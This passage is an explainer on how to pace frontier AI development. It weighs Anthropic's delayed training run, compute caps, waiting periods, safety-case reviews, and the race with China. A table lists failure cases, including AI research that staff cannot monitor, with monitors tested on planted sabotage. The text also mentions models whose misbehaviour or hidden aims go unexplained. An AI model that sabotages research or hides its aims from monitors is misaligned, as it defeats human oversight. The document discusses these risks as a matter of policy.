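| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months until the same two milestones | The rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model |
| 15% compute cap | About a year until AI progress becomes explosive | The cap starts in January 2027 |

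The first three estimates are Lifland's medians, and he stresses that the two for the longer wait are highly uncertain. The fourth is Larsen and Dean's rough figure. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because one measure happens once while the others continue, and the measures delay different events. The group also campaigns for compute caps, which is a reason for some caution about the last row.

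The first estimate is surprisingly low. A delay of 2.5 days is only about 6% of six weeks, so in this model the lab recovers nearly all the lost time. It continues to run experiments and improve its algorithms, and it can use what it has learned when pretraining begins in January. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views could be right, because Anthropic could lose customers by releasing its next product several weeks late while hardly changing the date at which AI becomes dangerous.

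The estimates also measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay is worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day they would have without it. A longer delay in which nobody fixes anything may achieve less. The right response therefore depends on why the safety case failed.

| Why the case fails | What should wait | What should end the wait |
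|---|---|---|
| Thieves could take the weights | Pretraining | Independent experts try to steal a dummy model from the real system and fail |
| Nobody can explain why the present model misbehaves | Pretraining | Researchers find the cause, and the correction works in smaller training runs |
| Staff can't properly monitor AI that does research | Use of the new model in research | Monitors catch planted sabotage at a rate the lab set beforehand |
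| Nobody can tell whether a model this capable would be safe | Most work that increases capabilities, through a cap or a longer pause | Better methods of judging the risk |

### Should safeguards set the pace?

Johnson reports that Amodei is open to compute caps but more enthusiastic about pauses that last until safeguards improve, because such pauses reward companies for making their technology safer. A cap slows a lab that solves a safety problem as much as one that ignores it, whereas a pause that ends when the problem is solved gives a lab that wants to move quickly a reason to solve it. Amodei suggests that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted.

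Westover argues against this approach in a post published the same day as Amodei's essay. He calls it safety-case-based pacing, meaning that a company must argue convincingly that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if outside auditors are not convinced. He mainly objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He argues that auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to approve, and that companies would continue much as before, now with the auditors' approval.

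Amodei's argument about incentives depends on how good the auditors are. Suppose a careful lab needs six months to make a model safe and then passes. A careless lab changes nothing and submits a new argument every month. If the auditors wrongly approve half of its arguments, it waits on average

1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 months

and the system has rewarded persuasion over safety. The careful lab gets the shorter wait only if the auditors approve fewer than one in six bad arguments. Nobody has shown that auditors can do this for the most capable models, so Westover's objection is strong today. It would weaken if the science of risk assessment improved, which he also wants.

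Westover adds that a lab can create risks even if it never deploys a dangerous model. Thieves could steal its algorithms, and if it waits to slow down until danger is close, it may not be able to stop in time. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Promises to stop later are also hard to believe, whereas slowing down now shows that the lab is serious and leaves more time for an international agreement.

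These points count heavily against a rule that applies only to deployment. They count less against Amodei's version, which could also block training and covers security. Anthropic's delay is an example, since the company held back a training run partly because the weights were not safe enough. The argument about the cliff still applies, because someone has to notice the danger early enough.

Westover concedes that pacing by safety case could also err in the other direction, by pausing so long that an adversary gets ahead or the public loses the benefits of AI. For now, he prefers simple limits that don't require anyone to judge a model. Besides a cap, he suggests making companies wait six months before using new models for AI research, or banning them from using any model made after January 2026 for that research. An official can check dates and chip hours more easily than a claim about a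 model's hidden aims.

A government could use both a cap and safety reviews. The cap would slow every lab while the science is weak, and a lab would still have to pass a review before a larger run. If a review were too lenient, the cap would limit the damage. A review could also stop a dangerous run that fits within the cap. Without one, a lab might save its whole allowance for a single very large run that nobody had examined.

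### Should companies set the pace?

Some critics object more to the people choosing the method than to the method itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's September essay before the delay to the next model was publicly known. He believes Amodei is sincere but points out that Anthropic went public despite Amodei's concern. Karpf thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He thinks outside monitoring works only when a government enforces it, and compares evaluators without that backing to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron.

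The November outline answers part of this objection, since it would let the government block a run against a company's wishes. It would also require more of Anthropic than the company does voluntarily, such as a wait of at least 60 days instead of 14. But a rule that slows every company equally protects whichever company is ahead, and many people think that is Anthropic. Legislators can accept Anthropic's evidence about the danger without letting the company write the rules, and they should ask its competitors and critics how each rule would affect the race.

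Anthropic can end the voluntary delay at any time, which is the weakness Karpf describes. But a company that waited for legislation before showing any restraint would have started the run in November.

### Would a delay hand the lead to others?

Amodei still rejects a general halt to AI development. He thinks it is infeasible, would deprive the world of great benefits, and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes people can build AI safely.

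On his figures, US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If they all delayed by six weeks and China did not slow down, they would lose about 12% to 23% of that lead. A company that delayed alone would lose a larger share of its lead over domestic rivals. If its nearest US rival is three months behind, six weeks is about half of that lead. A law that binds all US companies would prevent this loss to domestic rivals, which is a good reason for a lab that wants to be careful to support one.

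China might slow down too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies learn partly from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. Slower US progress would leave them less to copy or steal. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but subtracting the full delay from the US lead probably overstates how much of the lead would be lost.

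wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, makes a different argument against pausing. AI progress currently depends on a huge flow of investment, and once investors lose confidence, the money may not come back. A pause could then become an AI winter, a long period of little funding and slow progress. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of human extinction, a judgement that many readers will reject.

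Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading so soon after a stock market listing is weak evidence, and a pause of several years would be different. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. He is more sympathetic to adjusting the speed of development, but complains that nobody has agreed what this means in practice.

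The AI Futures Project accepts that the lead matters but reaches the opposite conclusion. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

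Amodei thinks less time is needed, but his estimates lead to a similar difficulty. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, but he describes a US lead over China of at most a year. His September plan therefore included both safety talks with China and chip export controls. If neither slows China enough, the United States would have to either give up its lead to get the extra time he wants or go ahead without that time.
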